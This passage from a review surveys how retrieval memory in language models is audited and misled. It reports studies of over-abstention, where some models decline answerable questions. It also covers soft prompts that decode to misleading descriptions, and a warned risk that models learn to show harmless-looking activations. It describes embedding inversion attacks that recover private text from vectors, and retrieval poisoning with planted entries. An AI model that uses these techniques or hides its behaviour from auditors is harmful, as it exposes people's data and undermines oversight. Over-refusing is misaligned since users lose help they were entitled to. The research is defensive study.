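Σ records how much these differences usually vary in each direction, so an unusual deviation counts for more than a common one. If D exceeds a threshold, the system flags the answer as unsupported. Yu and colleagues set the threshold and the linear map using 200 labelled examples.

On PubMedQA with Llama-3-8B, LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942 and took less than a millisecond per answer, while GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.948 and took about five seconds. But the researchers made the unsupported cases by swapping in evidence that contradicted the answer, and real errors can be subtler. They also ran a harder test that included evidence from the wrong source and evidence with key parts missing. LatentAudit's overall AUROC on this test was 0.96 to 0.98 on PubMedQA and 0.91 to 0.93 on HotpotQA,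 but only 0.82 to 0.86 for telling supported answers from partly supported ones on HotpotQA. Many real retrieval failures are probably of this kind, where the search finds only one of two necessary facts.

Yu and colleagues say they measure faithfulness, but their measure is closer to citation correctness. The distance shows whether the answer fits the evidence, not whether the evidence caused it. A model that had learned about Berlin in training would probably pass with document 1 in its input. LatentAudit also treats the retrieved text as a whole, so it can't trace an answer to a particular entry. An answer that repeats a false entry can pass too.

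LatentAudit needs access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-4. Yu and colleagues partly solve this with a cryptographic proof that the operator computed the score correctly. The proof takes about 11 milliseconds to produce and reveals neither the model's weights nor its internal vectors. It covers only the calculation, so an outsider still has to trust that a small distance means the evidence supports the answer.

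## What can an auditor still read when memory is stored as vectors?

An auditor can remove an entry and rerun the model whether the entry is a paragraph or a vector. But an auditor usually also wants to know what the entry contained. If the entry is a vector, how much the auditor can learn depends on what else the operator kept and on how well software can turn the vector back into words.

### Four kinds of memory bank

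The table assumes that the operator logs which entries the system selects.

| What the bank holds | What the model receives | Can the auditor read the entry? | Can the auditor read what the model received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Text and vectors | Soft tokens | Yes | No |
| Vectors made from text that the operator has deleted | Vectors | Only by reconstructing it | Only by reconstructing it |
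| Vectors that came out of training | Vectors | No, because there never was a text | No |

Hu and colleagues recommend text memory for legal and compliance work because people can inspect the entries, correct them and trace a decision back to them. Tracing still requires the removal tests, but the auditor can at least read each entry.

Systems that insert soft tokens usually start from ordinary text, which the operator can keep. ElasticMem keeps the source chunk beside its vectors, so an auditor knows which chunk the model used, but not what information the model received from it. Suppose a chunk says that Sam is allergic to shellfish and likes window tables. The four vectors the system passes on from it might carry the allergy, the seating preference, both or neither. With the same compression model, the auditor could regenerate the vectors from the chunk and compare them with the logged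 ones. This would expose a swapped vector, but it wouldn't show what information the model gets from the vectors.

An operator might delete the text to save space or protect privacy. The log then contains entry numbers and perhaps dates, and the auditor can learn the content only by reconstructing it.

### A bank that never contained documents

In *Mixture of Chapters*, Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026) added a bank of up to 262,000 vectors to a transformer. The vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network, so the bank is closer to parametric memory than to a store of documents.

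The bank has several chapters, each with the same number of vectors. For each input, the system averages the vectors of the input's tokens into one vector r, scores the chapters, and keeps the k best:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W r + b), \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(p, k)$$

The model then attends only to the vectors in the chosen chapters. The log is short because the system chooses chapters once per input rather than once per token. But an auditor can't learn anything about the content from an entry such as "chapter 12", and there is no original text to look up.

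With equal computation, the model with the bank reached a validation loss of 2.79, against 2.86 for a standard transformer (lower is better). It also forgot less during later training on instructions. After that training, it scored 62.1% on BoolQ, while the standard model scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Both models are small, and on the MMLU exam questions they scored 27.5% and 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

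Tibrewal and colleagues motivate the bank partly by the difficulty of inspecting and editing knowledge in ordinary weights. Their bank doesn't yet remove that difficulty, and they leave its interpretability to later work. An operator can delete one vector, but nobody knows which facts would disappear with it. Freezing the bank during instruction training made almost no difference, so an operator could keep it fixed. This would help an auditor a little, because "chapter 12" would refer to the same vectors in every log.

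### Why many researchers call latent memory opaque

Surveys mostly agree that latent memory is hard to audit. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) concludes that it saves tokens and time but sacrifices transparency and editability. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) justifies storing conversations as text by calling latent memory "difficult to inspect, edit, or attribute to concrete dialogue evidence." *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems that reason through unreadable vectors may become "less auditable, less diagnosable, and less accountable" as they grow more powerful. These are judgments rather than measurements, though some experiments support them.

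In *MemGen* (2025), a small add-on writes a few vectors, called soft tokens, into the model's working state while it solves a task. Decoding these vectors into words produced unreadable strings. Strings from the same group of vectors often shared an ending, such as "_pick", but the ending didn't reveal what the vectors did.

The researchers then removed one group of vectors at a time and counted the types of mistakes the model made on TriviaQA. Removing one group led to more planning errors, while removing another led to more errors in using tools and formatting answers. So an auditor can learn something about what vectors do without reading them. But the groups' functions overlap. Removing a group that seemed to help the model keep track of context also damaged its planning.

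### Vectors that decode to the wrong text

When a vector decodes to an unreadable string, the auditor can at least tell that the decoding has failed. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) showed that vectors can also decode to clear text unrelated to their effect.

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that training adjusts until a frozen model performs some task well. The usual way to decode it is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding has the highest inner product with it. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "cat" at (1, 0) and "tax" at (0, 1). The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) both decode to "cat", but they differ a lot and could affect the model differently. Infinitely many vectors around each word decode to that word.

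Khashabi and colleagues searched these regions deliberately. They picked a text t, and trained a prompt p of L vectors to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings E(t) of that text:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E(t)\|^2}{L}$$

Here ℓ measures errors on the task, and γ, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. The tasks included sorting news stories by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences, including a piece of computer code.

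On four of the five tasks, the decoded prompt overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy fell by at most 2% compared with unconstrained prompts. One prompt decoded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet it sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy. Prompts that decoded to a correct description of their task did no better than prompts that decoded to irrelevant text.

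This is strong evidence against decoding by nearest word, but weaker evidence that nobody can read latent memory. The researchers deliberately searched for misleading prompts, and the prompts encoded a task, not the content of a passage. All the models were versions of GPT-2, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, although the accuracy loss shrank as the models grew. A decoder trained to read these vectors might also do better than a nearest-word lookup.

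The risk is greatest when someone has a reason to mislead. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers a harmless decoded description, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

### Recovering text from search embeddings

Researchers have had much more success with the embeddings that systems use for search. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, look for the text x̂ whose embedding is most similar to the stored embedding e, where φ is the encoder:

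$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so their method, Vec2Text, guesses and corrects:

1. A model that has trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from e.
2. The encoder turns the guess into an embedding.
3. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
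4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 50 times, and the system keeps several candidates at each round.

The attacker must be able to send texts to the encoder but doesn't need its weights. Embedding five million training passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices. The table shows how well the method worked. Token overlap is an F1 score, which falls when the reconstruction omits tokens or adds wrong ones.

| Encoder | Average length of the text (tokens) | Reconstructed exactly (%) | Token overlap (%) |
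|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | 32 | 92.0 | 99 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 | 60.9 | 96 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 | 8.0 | 84 |

Exact recovery becomes rare with longer texts. On seven other datasets with texts of 125 to 128 tokens, about the length of the Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used, the token overlap between the recovered text and the original was only 52% to 65%. An auditor who had only the embedding of such a passage would probably learn its subject and many of its words, but couldn't rely on the details.

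Unlike most decoding methods, inversion lets the auditor check the reconstructed text by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored embedding. A perfect match almost certainly means the text is right, but a near match proves little, because the average similarity was 0.99 in all three rows of the table, including the one where 92% of the reconstructions contained an error.

Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on two encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The health texts were questions to a chatbot, not medical records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover.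 With GTR-base, the rates were 11.1% and 14.8%, far below the 92% reported by Morris and colleagues. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction and kept one candidate, so an attacker who used more rounds and candidates would probably recover more.

### The privacy cost

Sensitive information can be recovered from search embeddings, even though people can't read them directly. Hu and colleagues are therefore wrong about these embeddings when they argue that the low readability of latent memory gives it "intrinsic privacy protection" and makes it suitable for sensitive information. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes, which had been shortened to 32 tokens and given invented names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, so a reconstruction can get many details wrong and still expose the patient.

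Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that works for all encoders without this training. It recovered sensitive information from embeddings of Enron emails at a rate above 80% for every encoder tested.

Much of a text may be recoverable from its embedding. A company that uses a hosted vector database may therefore expose its documents to the host even if it sends only embeddings, as companies often do on the assumption that the host can't read them. Likewise, if a user asks for a conversation to be deleted and the operator deletes the text but keeps its embedding, much of the conversation may still be recoverable.

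One defence against inversion is to add random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that lowered search quality by only about 2% and reduced the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. They tested this only against their own attack, Vec2Text, and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* lists trouble with noisy embeddings among the weaknesses of Vec2Text that motivated a new method. Noise also hinders the auditor, who would use the same technique as an attacker to read a bank without source text. An operator who wants a bank to be both auditable and private is better off keeping the text and restricting who can open it.

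### NextMem

Search embeddings are made for finding entries and can be inverted only as a side effect. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes soft tokens designed to be turned back into text. The system adds two small sets of weights to Qwen3-8B, one to compress a passage into 15 vectors and one to reconstruct it. In training, the model first learns to copy text. Then one vector replaces the first 16 tokens of the passage, two replace the first 32, and so on, until 15 vectors stand for 240 tokens.

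On five datasets, the reconstructed text scored between 0.86 and 0.98 for word overlap with the original, where 1 is perfect. Storing the vectors at four bits per number barely changed the scores. So latent memory can be readable if its designers train it to be reversible.

But an overlap score can hide serious errors, as an invented profile of a woman named Alice shows. At 91 words, the reconstruction was almost perfect. At 190 words, near the length limit, it moved Alice from Los Angeles to San Francisco, changed the violin to a bass, and turned an adopted cat into a rabbit. At 263 words, beyond the limit, it ended with "She has no dietary restrictions," although the last sentence of the original said that Alice is severely allergic to peanuts.

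Zhang, Li and colleagues see this example as a sign of resilience, because the main events of Alice's life were preserved. For an auditor it is worse than gibberish, because nothing in the sentence suggests an error. Shorter entries reduce the risk, and the researchers used 128-token chunks in their main experiments. The auditor could also compress the reconstructed text again and compare the new vectors with the stored ones, as in the check for Vec2Text. In a test on one paragraph, changing a sentence mainly changed the vectors at the matching position, so a mismatch might show which sentence is wrong.

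### What the vectors contain and what the model takes from them

A perfect reconstruction would show the auditor what an entry contains, but not how much of it the model could use. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured both by having the model answer questions directly from the vectors, from the reconstructed text, and from the original text. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Dataset | From the vectors | From the reconstructed text | From the original text |
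|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 80.7 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD | 32.2 | 75.7 | 93.4 |
| LoCoMo | 28.7 | 54.1 | 69.9 |
| LongMemEval | 19.7 | 54.0 | 69.7 |

On LongMemEval, text reconstructed from the vectors led to the right answer almost three times as often as the vectors themselves. The vectors contained the information, but the model mostly failed to use it in that form. An auditor who reconstructed such an entry would find the fact and might wrongly conclude that the model could use it.

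ICAE, an older compression method, had the opposite strengths. Its reconstructions were worse on HotpotQA, with a word overlap of 0.79 against 0.98, but its model answered 85.7% of the questions correctly from the vectors, compared with 82.3% from the reconstructed text. ICAE makes 128 vectors per passage and uses a different language model, so the comparison between methods isn't strict. Still, it suggests that the quality of an entry's reconstruction is a poor guide to what the model gets from the entry.

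An auditor can test what the model took from an entry by changing the entry's content, as in the test that replaces "Berlin" with "Bonn". If the source text exists, the auditor replaces "shellfish" with "peanuts" in Sam's entry, compresses it again with the same software, and checks whether the restaurant recommendations now avoid peanuts. Without the source text, the auditor would have to edit a reconstruction, and any errors in it would make the result harder to interpret. A learned bank has no sentences to edit, so the auditor can only remove entries.

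### Turning a model's activity into words

An auditor can also examine the model's activations, the vectors inside the network, after it has processed the memory. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the original's information.

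A description of the model's activations is closer to what an auditor needs than a reconstructed entry, because it concerns the model's own state. But a description can preserve information without being true. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network, so an auditor should confirm a recurring theme by other means. The post also warns that developers might reward models for activations with harmless descriptions, which would teach the models to satisfy the reader.

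The method may not transfer directly to latent memory, because the two translating models learn from one model's activations, and soft tokens or a learned bank may differ considerably from those activations. Someone would have to train and test the translating models on such vectors before an auditor could rely on their descriptions. Even an accurate description of the model's state wouldn't show which memory entry had caused it.

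### Searching with vectors, answering from text

A system can avoid much of this trouble if it uses vectors internally but gives the model only text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, built such a system, LatentGraphMem. One model reads a long document in chunks and extracts short facts with three parts, such as "Alice, is allergic to, peanuts". It also turns each fact into an embedding u_i. When a question arrives, a second model turns it into an embedding v and scores every fact with a learned table of weights W:

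$$s_i = v^\top W u_i$$

The system writes out the k highest-scoring facts as text, and an unchanged language model answers from those facts alone. An auditor can therefore read everything the model received from memory.

With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, LatentGraphMem averaged 63.3% accuracy on three sets of questions about long texts. The same model scored 54.7% when it read the text itself, up to its length limit, and 54.6% with MemGen's unreadable vectors. So LatentGraphMem's readable input didn't lower accuracy here. But the ordinary retrieval system scored only 16.4%, far below the model without memory, which suggests that the researchers hadn't set it up well. With the two smaller answering models, MemGen's answers matched the wording of the reference answers more closely than LatentGraphMem's did.

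For an auditor, LatentGraphMem is close to ordinary retrieval, which also searches with vectors and inserts text. NextMem works similarly if it reconstructs an entry and gives the model the text, as it did for the more accurate answers in the table above. In both cases the log can record exactly what the model read, including a false statement such as "She has no dietary restrictions", but the auditor needs the original profile to tell that the statement is false. LatentGraphMem also limits how many facts it extracts from each chunk, so Alice's allergy might never enter the bank, and the auditor couldn't detect the omission from the list of retrieved facts.

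## When does retrieved memory mislead the model?

A retrieved entry can make a model perform worse than it would with no entry, as some of the banks that lowered reasoning scores did. Suppose a user asks when a small museum closes on Fridays. The search might return a page about the museum's café that gives no closing time, last year's opening hours, or a note that the model saved after guessing wrongly. Someone might also have deliberately added a false time to the bank. The model receives all of these as text in the same place, and nothing in the format marks one as less reliable than another.

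### Entries on the right topic that lack the answer

A search picks entries that resemble the question, so its wrong results are usually on the right topic. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly such a passage p misleads a model on a question q. They tell the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there, and compute

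$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score of 0.9 means the model would answer nine times out of ten even though the passage contains no answer. The researchers call a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2. They put a hard or weak passage next to the right one and asked the model questions from Natural Questions. The table shows percent accuracy.

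| Passages in the input | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 82.6 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Right passage and a weak distractor | 79.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Right passage and a hard distractor | 71.5 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

When asked which film has the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* instead of *Honeysuckle Rose*. Its input included the right passage, along with a distracting one that named *Smokey and the Bandit II* but identified this answer as a misconception.

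Even with better search, retrieved passages can mislead the model. When Amiraz and colleagues added a reranker, the irrelevant passages left in the top five were more distracting on average, probably because an irrelevant passage that the reranker ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model. A reranker can still be worth using, since it also moves more of the relevant passages into the top results.

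Retrieved memory misleads the model more when the right passage is missing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's factual scores were 30% to 40% lower with documents that didn't contain the answer than with no documents. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

Amiraz and colleagues tried a similar remedy, training Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each surrounded by the most distracting passages they could find. When the input lacked the answer, the share of Natural Questions the model answered correctly from its own knowledge rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When the input contained the answer, the model trained on distracting passages was slightly less accurate than the one trained on ordinary results (59.8% against 62.4%).

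### Guessing instead of abstaining

If neither the entries nor the weights contain the answer, the model should say that it doesn't know. To study this, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated search failures from model failures. They call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while it runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. On Musique, a set of multi-hop questions, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

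When the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, the leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer. Retrieval also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, because the retrieved text did answer many of the questions. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, since the models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, through their own knowledge, inference or luck.

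*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a cleaner test of 27 newer models. Its memory bank holds the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test has 700 questions that the bank can answer and 300 about things added to the game later, which the models hadn't learned in training either. One of the 300 is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B claimed that no such item exists and gave its value as 0. Llama 3.3 70B made up a value of 8 without retrieval but abstained once it had the wiki passages. The table shows average percentages across 40 configurations, because some models were run both with and without extended thinking.

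| Measure | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions on which the model admitted it didn't know | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Retrieval helped here, perhaps because a list of every other kind of horse armour makes it easier to notice that one is missing. But with one search, the models still denied that the item existed in about 14% of cases and guessed in about 30%. Searching again made them less careful and hardly more accurate. GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered with facts about a different creature, the Magma Cube.

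The prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the wiki, and Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether adding one would reduce the denials. They used only one game's wiki, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

Training a model to abstain more can make it decline questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to answer only from retrieved documents, abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some general-purpose models also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

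A failed search can make a model too cautious. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, two Qwen models treated the retrieved abstracts as complete and declined questions that they could sometimes answer without retrieval. Their scores were 0.21 and 0.18 lower with retrieval than without it.

Joren and colleagues suggest a compromise. A small model judges whether the context is sufficient, the answering model rates its own confidence, and a simple formula combines the two into one score. The system answers only if the score passes a threshold, which the operator can set higher for medicine than for trivia. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

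### Random passages

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that distracting passages lowered accuracy, while passages picked at random from Wikipedia did not and sometimes improved it by up to about 35%. This suggested that operators might add random text on purpose.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *The Powerless Noise* and looked for its cause. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the model found none, and the setup cut the output off after 15 tokens. Many answers therefore broke off early, or were "NO-RES" even though the right passage was there. Given only the right passage, Llama 3 mostly produced placeholder text such as underscores, and adding random passages happened to reduce this.

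The researchers then used the format each model was trained on, dropped the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, and allowed 100 tokens. The table shows percent accuracy with the right passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
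| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages lowered every model's accuracy, but by less than 3 points. A second revised prompt gave Qwen2.5 a small gain from noise, but no other model clearly gained. All the models are small, so the study doesn't show how large models react. Random text therefore seems mostly harmless, but there is no good reason to add it. *UNREAL* (2026) found that retrieved distractors lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew as the number increased.

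### When an entry contradicts the weights

An entry can also contradict what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models of that time followed a false entry when their own answer was right, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the entry was right.

| Model | Followed the false entry (%) | Kept its own wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
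| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

Models rarely ignored true entries but often followed false ones, especially when the false value was close to the truth or the model was unsure of its own answer. Claude Opus followed half as many false entries as GPT-4o and ignored almost the same number of true ones, so a model can resist false entries without ignoring more true ones.

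Studies disagree widely on how often models follow a text that contradicts their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the text 96% of the time. The 2021 study only swapped a name in an existing passage, while the 2024 study used fluent passages that argued for the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to this difference in evidence quality, though the studies also used different models. It also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks it should answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input contained a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

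*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text persuades models least on facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicts persuasion better than how well known it is. This is awkward because changing facts are a main reason to have a memory bank.

Entries can also contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency in every such task and abstained, while many other models relied on one of the sources without comparing them. Reporting such a conflict to the user at least shows that someone needs to check the bank.

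### Position and number

In controlled tests, accuracy depends on where the right passage appears in the input. When Mazuryk and colleagues gave Llama 2 the right passage and ten distracting ones under the original prompt, accuracy was 37.1% with the right passage next to the question, 25.7% with it farthest away, and 21.8% with it in the middle.

Positional bias is much weaker in real searches. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) reports that rearranging the top five and top ten results of actual retrieval systems had only a marginal effect on accuracy. Real results mix several relevant and distracting passages, so moving a relevant one to a better position tends to move a distracting one as well. Reordering the entries is therefore unlikely to help an ordinary system much.

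Retrieving more entries makes the input longer, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that a longer input lowers performance even when the model has all the evidence it needs. Each added entry may also be a distractor, and a few distractors can cause most of the harm. In a test with 100 irrelevant documents, *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that the model's attention to the right document fell by 76% when 10 of them were hard distractors. Filtering the documents afterwards usually recovered little, because a few hard distractors remained.

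The Minecraft test shows the benefits and drawbacks of a larger k for an operator. Each cell gives the model's percent accuracy on answerable questions, followed by the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it responded that it didn't know.

| Entries retrieved | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 / 82.7 | 50.2 / 81.7 | 58.5 / 43.7 |
| 5 | 69.9 / 82.7 | 67.9 / 75.3 | 77.6 / 33.7 |
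| 10 | 72.3 / 79.7 | 68.0 / 69.0 | 79.9 / 26.3 |

Retrieving five entries instead of one is clearly worthwhile for Gemma and Llama. Going from five to ten did not improve Llama's accuracy and lowered its caution by six points. For Qwen, every increase brought more right answers and more unsupported ones, so the best k depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Outdated entries

An outdated entry may come from an official source, so checking the source won't expose it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. In one case, doctors once recommended routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that recommendation. The researchers measured how often one outdated document made a model give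 a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without retrieval.

On the medical questions, an outdated document made 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers wrong and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's, even though the prompt only showed the document with its year. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. Many operators write similar instructions to stop models from making things up. With GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, one outdated document made 74 of 83 correct medical answers wrong, but only 2 of 18 in software and 12 of 46 in law. Ahmed and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.5's prompt contained the instruction to follow the document, so its rate is hard to compare with the others.

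Models also made poor use of dates. In 50 of the cases, the researchers changed only the date of the question, so that the old document was valid at one date and outdated at the other. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47.

A retrieved document can mislead a model even when the model can recognise it as outdated. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly.

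A system can also try to keep outdated entries out of the input. Ahmed and colleagues reranked the top four results with a score that gave equal weight to a document's cosine similarity with the question and its recency, scaled from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Documents that mentioned replacing earlier guidance got a bonus of 0.1. With correct dates, this cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points, but the share stayed above 50% in all four tests. For GPT-4o on medical questions, it fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. With wrong dates, the reranker never picked the current document, so it did worse than a plain search.

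The more promising remedy is to store each entry with its expiry date or a link to the entry that replaces it. Somebody has to maintain that information, and the newest document isn't always the one that applies.

### Entries the model wrote itself

An agent that saves its own notes can later retrieve a mistake as if it were evidence. Suppose it tries to book a table, mistypes the restaurant's name, and saves "this restaurant takes no online bookings". Every later search for the restaurant brings up the note, so the agent phones instead and never learns the note was wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error the central risk of agents that write down their own lessons, and points out that the damage grows the longer the agent runs.

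*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation from error reproduction. An error propagates when the agent retrieves it and acts on it. It reproduces when the agent then writes a new lesson based on that action, so deleting the original entry no longer removes the error. The restaurant note would have reproduced if the agent had then saved "small restaurants prefer phone calls".

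*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent that retrieves records of earlier runs. When the agent's initial memory contained errors, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though it added nothing new to the memory.

*MemDoctor* (2026) traced errors from memory to answer by changing values in the memory of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, which handles text and images. The altered values raised the failure rate by 43 points, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers, so a reader who checked those citations would have found a false record that supported the answer.

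In the same test, distracting entries did not measurably change the failure rate, which was 8% with and without them. An agent's memory probably differs from a Wikipedia-sized bank here because it contains fewer near-matches for each question.

To limit such errors, a system can require each lesson to cite the specific events behind it. An agent that wants to save "this service is unreliable" would have to cite, for example, three failures. This helps prevent careless generalisations, but it doesn't help if the agent recorded the events wrongly. An agent can also repair some errors. When *MemDoctor* told the agent that an answer was wrong and gave it up to five rounds to find the cause, the agent recovered the right answer in 62% of 247 cases. In normal use, though, often nobody tells the agent that it was wrong.

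### Entries that someone planted

Anyone who can add text to a memory bank can try to change the model's answers, which is a risk for banks that take in web pages, emails, support tickets or widely edited wikis. Because the model receives only the top k entries, a few false ones that rank high for a chosen question can be enough to mislead it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of such attacks, reported that five planted texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time in banks with millions of texts. The defences it tested were not sufficient.

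Instructing the model to abstain when unsure gives limited protection. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters by editing one passage to support a wrong answer and placing it among other retrieved passages. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. But when a false passage was present, they answered 41.6% of the questions and repeated the false name in 63% of those answers, or about a quarter of the questions.

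Instructing the model to abstain when the context is insufficient does not stop false or outdated passages from misleading it. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, such a passage is sufficient if it clearly states an answer.

Setiawan also tested two defences. A check for conflicts in the answering model cut the rate of answers from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. A separate model that checks whether one text implies another kept more of the correct answers but failed when the answering model had already learned the same false claim. Once someone suspects an answer, influence tests like ContextCite can help find the entry behind it.

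These defences act after the false entry has been stored and retrieved. An operator can also restrict who may add entries, record where each came from, and require that two independent sources agree before the system gives an important answer. Requiring agreement helps little if one attacker can plant both sources, and it blocks true answers that appear only once in the bank.

### Do stronger models resist better?

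Distracting passages mislead larger models somewhat less. In the tests with hard distractors, the Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 11.1 points, the one with 8 billion lost 6.7 and the one with 70 billion lost 5.9. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distraction score of 0.97 for the smallest of these models and 0.04 for the largest.

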